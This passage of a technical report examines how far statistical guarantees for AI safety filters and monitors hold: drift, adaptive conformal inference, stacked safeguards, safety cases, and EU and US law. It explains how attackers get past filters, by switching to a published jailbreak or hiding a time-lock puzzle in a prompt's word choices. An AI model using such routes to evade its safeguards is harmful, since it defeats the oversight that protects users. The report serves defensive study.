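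Tabbara and colleagues trained five versions of the network and tested each in 50 runs. The car collided or left the road in 46% of runs with no filter, and in 2% to 22% with the filters. The network with the largest correction (2.37) had the worst result, and the one with the smallest (0.87) had the best. The researchers attribute the worst result to excessive caution, which made that filter use its fallback too often. That is plausible, but a large correction also means that the network was inaccurate to begin with, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

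An ensemble of all five let the controller continue if any member's corrected estimate was positive, and otherwise used the fallback of the member with the highest estimate. It had violations in 4% of runs, compared with 8% for the average member, but did no better than the best member.

A second stage restores the guarantee. The researchers freeze the whole system, including the correction, run it from N new starting states drawn from the deployment distribution, and count the complete runs that fail. The binomial bound then applies to the failure rate of complete runs. With 95% confidence, that rate would be at most about 12% after two failures in 50 runs, or about 5.2% after 40 failures in 1,000.

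This works because the second test includes every state the filter leads the car into. The test still assumes future starting states come from the same distribution as those tested. In the simulation, the other vehicles hold constant speeds, whereas real drivers would react to a car that brakes early. If the engineers change the correction again, they need a new set of runs.

The same approach suits a filter around an AI agent. If a developer collects the agent's actions with the filter off and then labels them, the data will have no examples of what the agent does after the filter blocks an action. The test should therefore run whole tasks with the filter on.

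### Reweighting the test cases

If the mix of conditions changes but the failure rate in each condition doesn't, a developer can often correct the old results without testing again. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift.

Suppose a robot had 27 collisions in 2,700 test runs on dry floors and 33 in 300 runs on wet floors, for an overall rate of 2%. A new customer's floors are wet in 40% of runs instead of 10%. To estimate the collision rate there, we weight each wet run by 4 (40/10) and each dry run by 2/3 (60/90). This gives 27 × 2/3 + 33 × 4 = 150 collisions in 3,000 weighted runs, so the expected rate is 5%.

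Weights that vary this much make the estimate less precise. By a standard approximation, the 3,000 weighted runs give about the same precision as 1,500 unweighted ones.

Reweighting needs no new collision labels, only a record of how often the floor is wet. But for a language-model filter's missed-harm rate, the developer would need to know the mix of harmful requests, which can't be found without labels. Reweighting also can't help with a condition absent from the test, because there are no results from that condition to weight. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers weighted methods for conformal guarantees.

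A developer who expects drift but can't calculate the weights can choose them in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* bounds the resulting loss of coverage by a weighted sum of total-variation distances. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the drift, by an amount the developer usually can't measure.

### Adaptive conformal inference

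Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the filter's margin after every prediction. The filter keeps a working error level αₜ. A lower αₜ means a larger safety margin. After each step, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 if the latest prediction fell outside its margin and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 0.045 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.005. Nine correct predictions therefore cancel one error, which keeps the long-run error rate near 10%.

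The bound on this average holds for any sequence of cases. After T steps, the error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (Tλ).

If α₁ is also 0.1, the difference is at most 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 steps. After 100 steps it could be 19 points, so the error rate could still be 29%.

The rule guarantees nothing about the next case, and the errors could fall on the steps where they do the most damage. The average error rate is also partly a matter of definition, because the margin becomes infinite when αₜ drops below zero, and an infinite margin always counts as correct. A filter with a very poor predictor can therefore meet its target by repeatedly switching to the fallback, whether or not the fallback is safe.

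*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this rule in a filter called ACoFi, for vehicles that navigate by camera images. The filter predicts the safety value of a proposed action. After the vehicle moves, the filter calculates an updated value from the new image. If the prediction overestimated safety by more than the margin, the filter becomes more cautious.

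ACoFi needs no human labels, but its feedback comes from the same learned network that made the prediction. If the network rates a dangerous spot as safe both before and after the vehicle reaches it, the filter records no error. The theorem limits how often the network's predictions are too optimistic when judged against its own later estimates. It doesn't limit collisions, and Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee.

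In one simulation, a car had to reach goals while avoiding fixed and movable obstacles. Without a filter, it spent an average of 287.2 of 1,000 steps in states that the network rated unsafe. That fell to 140.1 with a fixed threshold and 19.9 with ACoFi at α = 0.1. ACoFi used the fallback only slightly more than the fixed threshold did (463 steps against 435), so most of its improvement over the fixed threshold probably came from better timing. Both filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.92 without a filter to 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with ACoFi.

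In a simpler simulation, the researchers added random disturbances to the car's speed and steering that were absent during training. The car averaged 17.8 steps per run below the safety threshold with no filter, 3.4 with the fixed-threshold filter and 2.4 with ACoFi.

### A transfer test with language models

Kotte tested how a language-model filter performs when it moves to a new kind of text. The filter releases an answer only if the answer's reliability score passes a threshold, and the target is at most 10% error among released answers. Kotte set thresholds on news articles and applied them to social media posts or Wikipedia text, and set thresholds on trivia questions and applied them to Google queries. The tasks were picking out names and answering questions, so the tests did not cover harm detection.

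The fixed threshold missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers. Adaptive conformal inference also missed it on 14 of 16, at each of the seven adjustment speeds Kotte tried. In the exceptions, the filter withheld nearly everything.

The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new material. By the abstention floor, a filter therefore had to withhold at least a third of the answers, and more than 80% in the hardest cases, to keep the error rate among released answers to 10%. The adaptive rule instead pushed the error rate across all questions towards 10%, counting each withheld answer as having no error. Like the phone agent's target, this allows a higher error rate among the answers released.

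Adaptation worked much better under gradual drift. When Kotte calibrated on the earlier part of each data set and tested on the later part, the fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 settings and the adaptive one in 1 of 25. A developer can reasonably use an adaptive threshold for slow changes, but shouldn't rely on it when moving a filter to a new product.

### Monitors that are valid at any stopping time

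A monitor can raise an alarm when a guarantee has probably failed, rather than try to preserve it. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) warns that an ordinary statistical test, repeated every day, will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. With an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in a month is about 79%.

An anytime-valid monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs and whenever someone checks it. The betting method described earlier for certifying a filter can be used as such a monitor by betting that the failure rate has risen. Suppose the claimed rate is 0.1% and the developer wants to detect a rise to 0.6%. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1, multiplies it by 6 after each failure, and reduces it by about 0.5% after each success. It raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If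 the failure rate never exceeds 0.1%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

If the rate is 0.6% from the start, the alarm sounds after about 650 labelled cases on average. Detecting a smaller change takes much longer, about 8,000 cases with a bet designed for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

A long period of good results can also delay the alarm, because the monitor loses almost all its wealth while the filter works well. After 10,000 cases at the claimed rate, the monitor would typically need more than 6,000 further cases to detect the rise to 0.6%. To avoid this, a developer can start new bets at intervals and divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among them. Farran's monitor combines many bets and estimates when the change began.

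Monitors differ mainly in the feedback they need. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a monitor that uses a stream of labelled cases to calculate a lower bound on the average loss so far, then compares that bound with the loss in testing. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to detect harmful changes with fewer true labels. Other monitors need no labels because a second model predicts the errors, but their alarms are only as reliable as those predictions. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) adds that some monitors themselves assume exchangeability, which a system that keeps adapting can violate.

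Kotte also built a filter that releases answers only at thresholds where an upper bound on the error rate, valid at all times, is below the target. It never exceeded the target on the 16 transfers, but only because it withheld every answer. On easier material, it met its targets while releasing 65% to 97% of answers, though some of these tests allowed an error rate of 40%.

This filter needs labels for the answers it withholds as well as those it releases. Kotte proves that no method that learns only from released answers can keep the running error rate below the target under arbitrary shift. An opponent can make the first released answer wrong, which puts the error rate at 100%, and the only defence is to release nothing. The developer of a harm filter can get the labels by having people judge a random sample of all requests, including blocked ones, and can run the blocked requests privately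 to see what the user would have received.

### Why an attacker has no fixed distribution

Suppose attackers know 100 jailbreak methods, and a filter always stops 99 of them but always misses the other one. If attackers choose a method at random, the filter misses 1% of attacks, and a large random sample will confirm this. If one attacker then publishes the method that works and everyone switches to it, the miss rate becomes 100%.

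Both shift bounds remain correct in this example, but neither helps the developer because each comes to 100%. The total-variation distance is 99%, so the first bound is 1% + 99% = 100%. The successful method is 100 times as common as before, so the second is 100 × 1% = 100%.

More test cases from before the switch would only have made the 1% estimate more precise. The distribution of attacks depends on the filter, because attackers choose methods that it lets through. If the developer blocks the published method, attackers will look for another, and the distribution will change again.

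A developer can model how people will react to the filter. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives guarantees that hold when people change their inputs in response to a model, but these guarantees depend on assumptions about how people will change them. Such assumptions may suit loan applicants, whose options are limited, better than attackers who invent new methods.

Frequent retraining can shorten the time a jailbreak works. Because human labels are expensive, *JailbreaksOverTime* proposes a detector that retrains on its own labels. But the detector could label a successful new attack as harmless and then learn from that mistake.

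Two kinds of claim hold against an adaptive attacker. A deterministic claim, such as the one for erase-and-check, covers every attack in a defined set, whichever one the attacker picks. The guarantee of an anytime-valid monitor with accurate labels also holds for deliberately chosen cases, but the monitor can raise the alarm only after some attacks have succeeded.

### The 2025 theorem on filtering

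*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models can't be made safe by a fast external filter on their prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds apart.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is an encrypted message that is quick to create but takes a long series of calculations to open, even with many computers working in parallel. In the proof, an attacker hides such a puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model extracts the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the prompt looks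 like any other.

The researchers build their model to solve hidden puzzles, and they acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence that any deployed model behaves this way.

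A companion theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. For every model, there is a second model with a similar running time and a definition of harm under which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. But the proof relies on a definition of harm chosen to make detection hard. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

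The cryptographic assumption could also turn out to be false. The main construction relies on repeated squaring being difficult with a number that is the product of two secret primes, as in RSA encryption. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the affected methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers that the weaknesses are in a different family, 256-bit elliptic curves, and that RSA might be fine for now. A large quantum computer would break the RSA-based puzzle, but researchers have built other time-lock puzzles on mathematics that may resist quantum attacks.

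The theorem by Ball and colleagues supports the claim that no fast external prompt filter works for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that developers can't achieve safety with filters that have no access to a model's internal workings. The theorem doesn't give a miss rate for any particular filter, or contradict one measured on a stated model and distribution. It also doesn't cover a prompt filter with as much computing power as the model, or one that reads the model's internal activations. A developer can still make a claim about a filter around one named model, but can't assume it will hold for the next model.

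## Combining separate guarantees into a claim about the whole system

Even a sound claim about a filter around one named model covers only part of what can reach users. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests, 500 of them through an old interface that its filter doesn't cover. The filter catches 99% of the other 9,500, so it misses 95 and sends 9,405 to a weaker fallback model. That model gives dangerous help in 2% of cases, or about 188. If the main model answers every request that the filter misses or never checks, about 783 harmful requests succeed, and the system as a whole stops only about 92%.

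This count also treats each request separately, so it leaves out harm that builds up over many acceptable steps, as when an agent leaks a confidential report by emailing one innocent-looking paragraph a day. The developer has to test for that failure over the whole series of emails.

### Two filters in a row

Developers often add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss 1% × 1% = 0.01%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, both miss 1%, and the second filter stops nothing extra. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that also covers the cases in between:

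joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 1% and a correlation of only 0.1, the joint miss rate is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent filters.

Two filters can have a correlation of about this size just because some attacks are harder than others. Suppose one attack in ten is hard, and each filter misses 10% of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones. Each filter then misses 1% of all attacks. Even if their misses among the hard attacks are independent, 1% of the hard attacks get past both filters, which is 0.1% of all attacks.

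Filters trained on similar data usually share more than this. A disguise missing from the training examples is new to both filters, and if the labelling instructions left out a type of harm, both have learned to pass it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or share characteristics. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues more generally that stacking alignment techniques adds no protection if they all fail under the same conditions.

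### Programs that fail together

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable systems from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random test cases, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently.

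Some of the same mistakes appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, like the hard attacks in the example.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) measures dependence by dividing the actual joint failure rate by the product of the separate rates. The result is 1 for independent failures and 10 for the two filters in that example. In software for protecting a nuclear reactor, the ratio for pairs of faults ranged from far above 1 to far below it. Some pairs never caused a joint failure, because one program's errors were always a wrong 1 and the other's always a wrong 0. Diverse programs can therefore fail together less often than independent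 ones would, but a developer has to measure whether they do. In a NASA experiment that Bishop describes, a vote among three programs reduced the failure rate by only a factor of four, on average, compared with a single program.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using different agents, models and programming languages did not remove the dependence. Voting still helped, since the average three-program vote failed on 131 cases, while the average single program failed on 387. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been 173.

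In a stack of filters, a flag from any one of them usually blocks the request, so a single correct filter can stop a harmful request that the others miss. A majority vote can lose this benefit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. However, a stack also blocks a harmless request when just one filter flags it by mistake.

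### Measuring joint misses

To measure joint misses, a developer runs every filter on the same random sample of harmful cases, including cases that another filter has already blocked, and counts those that all the filters miss. Showing a joint miss rate of at most 0.01%, with 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 cases without a joint miss. Showing that one filter misses at most 1%, with the same confidence, takes 299 cases without a miss. Multiplying the 1% bounds for two filters gives 0.01% with far less testing, but only by assuming that the filters' misses are independent.

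Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. They ran automated attacks with 100 harmful requests, first against each safeguard alone and then against all seven together. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time against the strongest safeguard, a guard classifier, and 2% against all seven, a difference too small to interpret.

The results without that classifier are more informative. The best of the other six safeguards let 65% of attacks through alone, and all six together let 57% through. The separate tests had predicted 47%, the share of attacks that got past every one of the six when each was tested alone, so combining them produced less than half of the predicted improvement. The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with the 60 predicted from the separate tests. No safeguard had refused the other 23 alone.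 Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which affects how the rest of the system responds.

The experiment also shows that a correlation between safeguards has to be compared with a baseline. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that, so much of the overlap probably arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. The models were small and old, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current products. But other developers can copy the method by testing their filters on the same inputs, including an unprotected model for comparison, and then attacking the whole system.

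### Adding failure rates and βs

A system often fails if any one of its parts fails. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if two such parts have failure rates of at most ε₁ and ε₂, the system's failure rate is at most ε₁ + ε₂, whether or not the failures are independent.

The chances that an unlucky sample makes a bound false add up in the same way. If two bounds each have 99% confidence, both are true with at least 98% confidence, even if the developer computed them from the same sample. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, instead multiplies the confidence levels of independent verifications, which gives 98.01%. Independence therefore makes almost no difference here, whereas it made a hundredfold difference for the two filters.

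The union bound becomes less practical when there are many events. Suppose a car estimates its position from camera images, and its developer wants every estimate in a 100-step run to stay within an error margin with 95% probability. The union bound allows each step only a 0.05% chance of error. A conformal margin at that level needs at least 1,999 calibration runs, and the margin may be too wide to be useful.

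*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses a less wasteful method. It calibrates error margins for whole runs and varies them by region of the state space, because perception is worse in some states, such as at high speeds that blur the images. It then calculates every state the vehicle can reach if the errors stay within those margins. The calculation is deterministic, but the final claim is statistical because it relies on the margins. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) also combines calibrated perception with a safe planner to get a statistical assurance for the whole navigation system.

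### An invoice agent, worked through

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices, and a failure is a payment to a fraudster. A learned filter approves most payments and holds suspicious ones for a clerk. The company has the following evidence, with figures invented for this example.

| Part | Kind of claim | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Deterministic | It makes no payment without approval from the filter or the clerk. |
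| Filter, approvals | PAC-style | It approves a fraudulent payment on at most 0.1% of invoices (99% confidence). |
| Filter, holds | PAC-style | It holds at most 5% of invoices (99% confidence). |
| Clerk | PAC-style | The clerk approves a fraudulent payment on at most 1% of held invoices (99% confidence). |
| Other routes | Empirical | In 200 hours, testers found no way for the agent to move money outside the payment service. |

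A fraudulent payment can go through the payment service only if the filter or the clerk makes a mistake. The failure rate is therefore at most 0.1% + 5% × 1% = 0.15%. The three βs add up to 3%, so the confidence is at least 97%.

The testers' result has no failure rate that the company could add to this sum. The company can say that if the agent has no other way to move money, at most 0.15% of invoices lead to a fraudulent payment, with 97% confidence. Without that condition, its claim about the whole system is only empirical. A filter ten times better would lower the bound to 0.06% but leave the condition in place. To remove the condition, the company could have its bank reject every transfer that doesn't come from the payment service, which would replace the testers' empirical result with a deterministic guarantee. The bounds would still assume that fraudsters don't change their methods.

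### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much confidence such an argument justifies. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby.

The example is a fragment of a hypothetical safety case about cyber misuse. The overall claim is that a company can detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days, with one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. The claim for each stage depends on the strength of its evidence and on an assumption, for example that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. That makes six components, and the seventh is the assumption that the three stages follow one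 another without delay.

All seven components have to hold. Barrett and colleagues set a target of 95% confidence for the fragment's main claim and calculated the confidence p that each component would need if all seven had the same confidence. Multiplying the confidences gives p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. Adding the doubts gives 7(1 − p) = 0.05, so p is 99.29%. An argument with 70 components would need about 99.93% confidence in each. The paper presents both methods as relying on independence, but adding the doubts is the union bound, which doesn't assume independence.

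The 99.3% figure is the solution to an equation, not anyone's estimate. To show how confidence falls, Barrett and colleagues also made up strengths of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence. Confidence in the main claim was then about 20% when calculated by multiplication and zero when calculated by adding doubts.

They did estimate probabilities for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a safety case. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the experts, in 40 different roles. The panel gave a 67% probability to the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, but instances of one model can all make the same mistake. The panel was better calibrated than human forecasters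 on 100 questions with known outcomes, but no such check exists for the defeaters.

Under Assurance 2.0, a high probability doesn't outweigh an unresolved defeater. If there is evidence that the company would ignore its shutdown procedure under pressure, every claim that depends on the procedure counts as unsupported until the developer refutes the objection, changes the system to address it, or accepts whatever minor risk remains.

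Barrett and colleagues caution that their result applies to independent claims that must all be true. In practice, the same staff and budget affect both detection and shutdown, so doubts about the two may overlap, and confidence in the combined claim may be higher than either calculation suggests. Several different arguments for the same claim could also raise confidence, provided they don't share a weakness. The calculation also penalises thoroughness, because a developer who writes down a previously unstated assumption gets a lower figure.

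Many safety specialists oppose putting numbers on this kind of confidence. Graydon and Holloway reviewed the available methods and found that their proponents usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them, and that some methods gave implausible results. In another study, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of such methods and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their calculations are conservative and begin only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. But they say that the absolute values have little significance and that the calculations are best used to compare arguments or find weak points.

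This reply supports using the numbers inside a company to decide what to work on next, but not publishing "95% confidence that the system is safe". That figure combines people's judgements, and readers could easily mistake it for the confidence level of a PAC-style claim.

### Multiplying rates in functional safety

Engineers of cars and industrial machinery do multiply probabilities, but theirs describe physical events. Their field, functional safety, covers the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. The calculation that Hess and colleagues take from its standards, which laws or contracts may make binding, amounts to

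R_HB · P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C) ≤ A_H.

R_HB is the rate of hazardous behaviour, P(E|HB) is the probability that it leads to a critical event, P(C|E) is the probability that the system can't control that event, and P(S|C) is the probability that severe harm follows. A_H is the acceptance criterion, the highest risk allowed.

Suppose a delivery robot's task software issues a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and someone is in the way one time in ten. The robot then fails to avoid a collision one time in 100, and one collision in ten causes a severe injury. The risk is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one severe injury in a million hours. If the limit is one in ten million hours, a filter could meet it by reducing the rate of failure to avoid a collision from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

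This multiplication doesn't require independence, because each probability applies to cases in which the previous event has already happened. But engineers have to measure each probability in those cases. A braking test in an empty corridor may not show how often the robot fails when a person steps out in front of it.

Hess and colleagues explain that a safety filter mainly lowers P(C|E). It reduces this probability to zero only in the ideal case, where engineers know all the possible disturbances and measure the system's state accurately. A learned filter can contribute an upper bound on P(C|E), with a confidence level. To show with 95% confidence that P(C|E) is at most 1 in 1,000, the developer must observe 2,995 critical events without a loss of control. The robot in the example meets one such event per 1,000 hours, so observing that many in normal operation would take about three million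 hours. Engineers would have to stage the events instead and argue that they resemble real ones.

The filter also can't identify the hazards or define the operating domain. Hess and colleagues assign those tasks to other parts of the development process. Under the standards they review, the system should detect when it is leaving that domain and bring itself to a "minimal risk condition".

For a chatbot, the calculation is less stable because attackers influence several factors at once. When a jailbreak spreads, harmful requests may become more common and the filter may miss a larger share of them, so an estimate made by multiplying last month's rates can be far too low.

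## What laws, regulators and courts require behind a safety claim

A functional-safety calculation needs an acceptance criterion, which for machines and cars can come from a standard or a regulation. The main laws on advanced AI models set no numerical criterion for a filter. These laws require developers to describe their tests and safeguards, and consumer law penalises claims that mislead people or lack evidence.

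### Target failure rates for machines

IEC 61508, the most general functional-safety standard, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a limit on dangerous failures, and the form of that limit depends on whether the function is needed more than once a year.

| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour | Testing without a failure for 95% confidence |
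|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | below 1 in 100,000 | 29 uses, or 300,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | below 1 in a million | 299 uses, or 3 million hours |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 10 million | 2,995 uses, or 30 million hours |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 million | 29,956 uses, or 300 million hours |

The limits come from the standard, and the last column applies the zero-failure bound to them. A delivery robot's filter intervenes far more often than once a year, so the hourly limits apply to it.

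Engineers rarely rely on testing alone to meet these limits. They calculate the hardware's failure rate from data on how often its parts break, which gives a probabilistic claim. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 addresses such design mistakes by prescribing development and review methods that become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. A trained network's wrong judgements are closer to bugs than to broken parts, but nobody can review its weights line by line, so neither approach fits it well.

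Two newer documents deal with AI components. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but imposes no requirements. Hess and colleagues note that it highlights supervision functions that keep an AI system within defined safety limits, but does not analyse how particular safety filters contribute. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and supplements two car standards, one on faults and one on hazards that arise when everything works as designed. Neither document gives failure rates for neural networks, so the developer has to derive a target from the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle and argue that the evidence meets it. A PAC-style claim can support that argument if the test cases represent real driving, but Hess and colleagues warn that data from the edges of the operating domain are rare and expensive to collect.

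The EU's 2022 type-approval regulation for self-driving vehicles gives an indicative limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Showing that a vehicle meets this limit by testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

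### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and the control of critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider's instructions for customers must include the accuracy level and how it was measured. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include any known circumstances that could change the expected performance. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance.

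These articles call for a measured rate and a pass mark but don't specify a number or a confidence level. A company that tests a hiring filter on 200 applications could meet the wording with a purely empirical claim. A PAC-style bound would also give the customer a measure of the uncertainty that comes from the small sample.

The high-risk duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

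Different duties already apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, their providers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

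Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A developer that reports a filter's 99% block rate but leaves out an interface the filter doesn't cover could therefore be fined even if the 99% is correct.

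### What the Code of Practice asks for

Most large developers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can use to demonstrate compliance. Its safety and security chapter lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs among possible safeguards, and says safeguards should withstand attacks such as jailbreaking.

Developers who sign the Code promise evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the conditions tested. External validity means the result is informative about conditions outside the test, which is difficult to achieve because of distribution shift and adaptive attackers. Reproducibility means someone else could repeat the evaluation and get a similar result.

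A signatory must also estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, and may do so in numbers or in words. It then compares the risk with its own acceptance criteria and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for gains in the model's abilities after testing, for tests that did not reveal everything the model can do, and for safeguards that someone bypasses or turns off.

This resembles the extra margin a barrier filter needs when its model is inaccurate, but the Code gives no formula for its size. Suppose a company decides that its filter may miss 1% of dangerous requests, and a test supports an upper bound of 0.8%. The company has to argue that a margin of 0.2 percentage points is enough to cover jailbreaks nobody has invented yet, which would be hard to do from the test alone.

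Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model. In it, they must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer could list putting a new model behind the old filter as one such condition. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help officials understand a test but can't confirm its result, because five harmless samples would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most 45%.

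The chapter therefore mainly requires empirical claims, supported by an argument for extending them to real use. Martino Lena objects that it names the stages at which developers must disclose information but lets them define what is relevant at each one. Under some parts of the chapter, developers must also justify their choices, such as the criteria for acceptable risk, but they still have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification.

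### SB 53, the RAISE Act and federal rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and imposes the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, apply safeguards and judge whether the safeguards are adequate. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company.

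A developer can meet all these duties with empirical claims and descriptions of its own procedures. SB 53 sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't require a confidence level.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own framework. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

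The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. Suppose a company announces that its filter misses at most 0.1% of requests for help with biological weapons, then discovers that the test prompts had leaked into the training data. If its staff had taken sensible precautions and believed the figure, the exception probably protects the original announcement. An honest belief based on a test that nobody had checked might not be reasonable. The company could hardly claim good faith if it repeated the figure after finding the leak.

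SB 53 is also narrow in subject. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. SB 53 would not normally cover a false statement about a filter for self-harm conversations, although other laws could.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer would have had to defend the safety of the release itself. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

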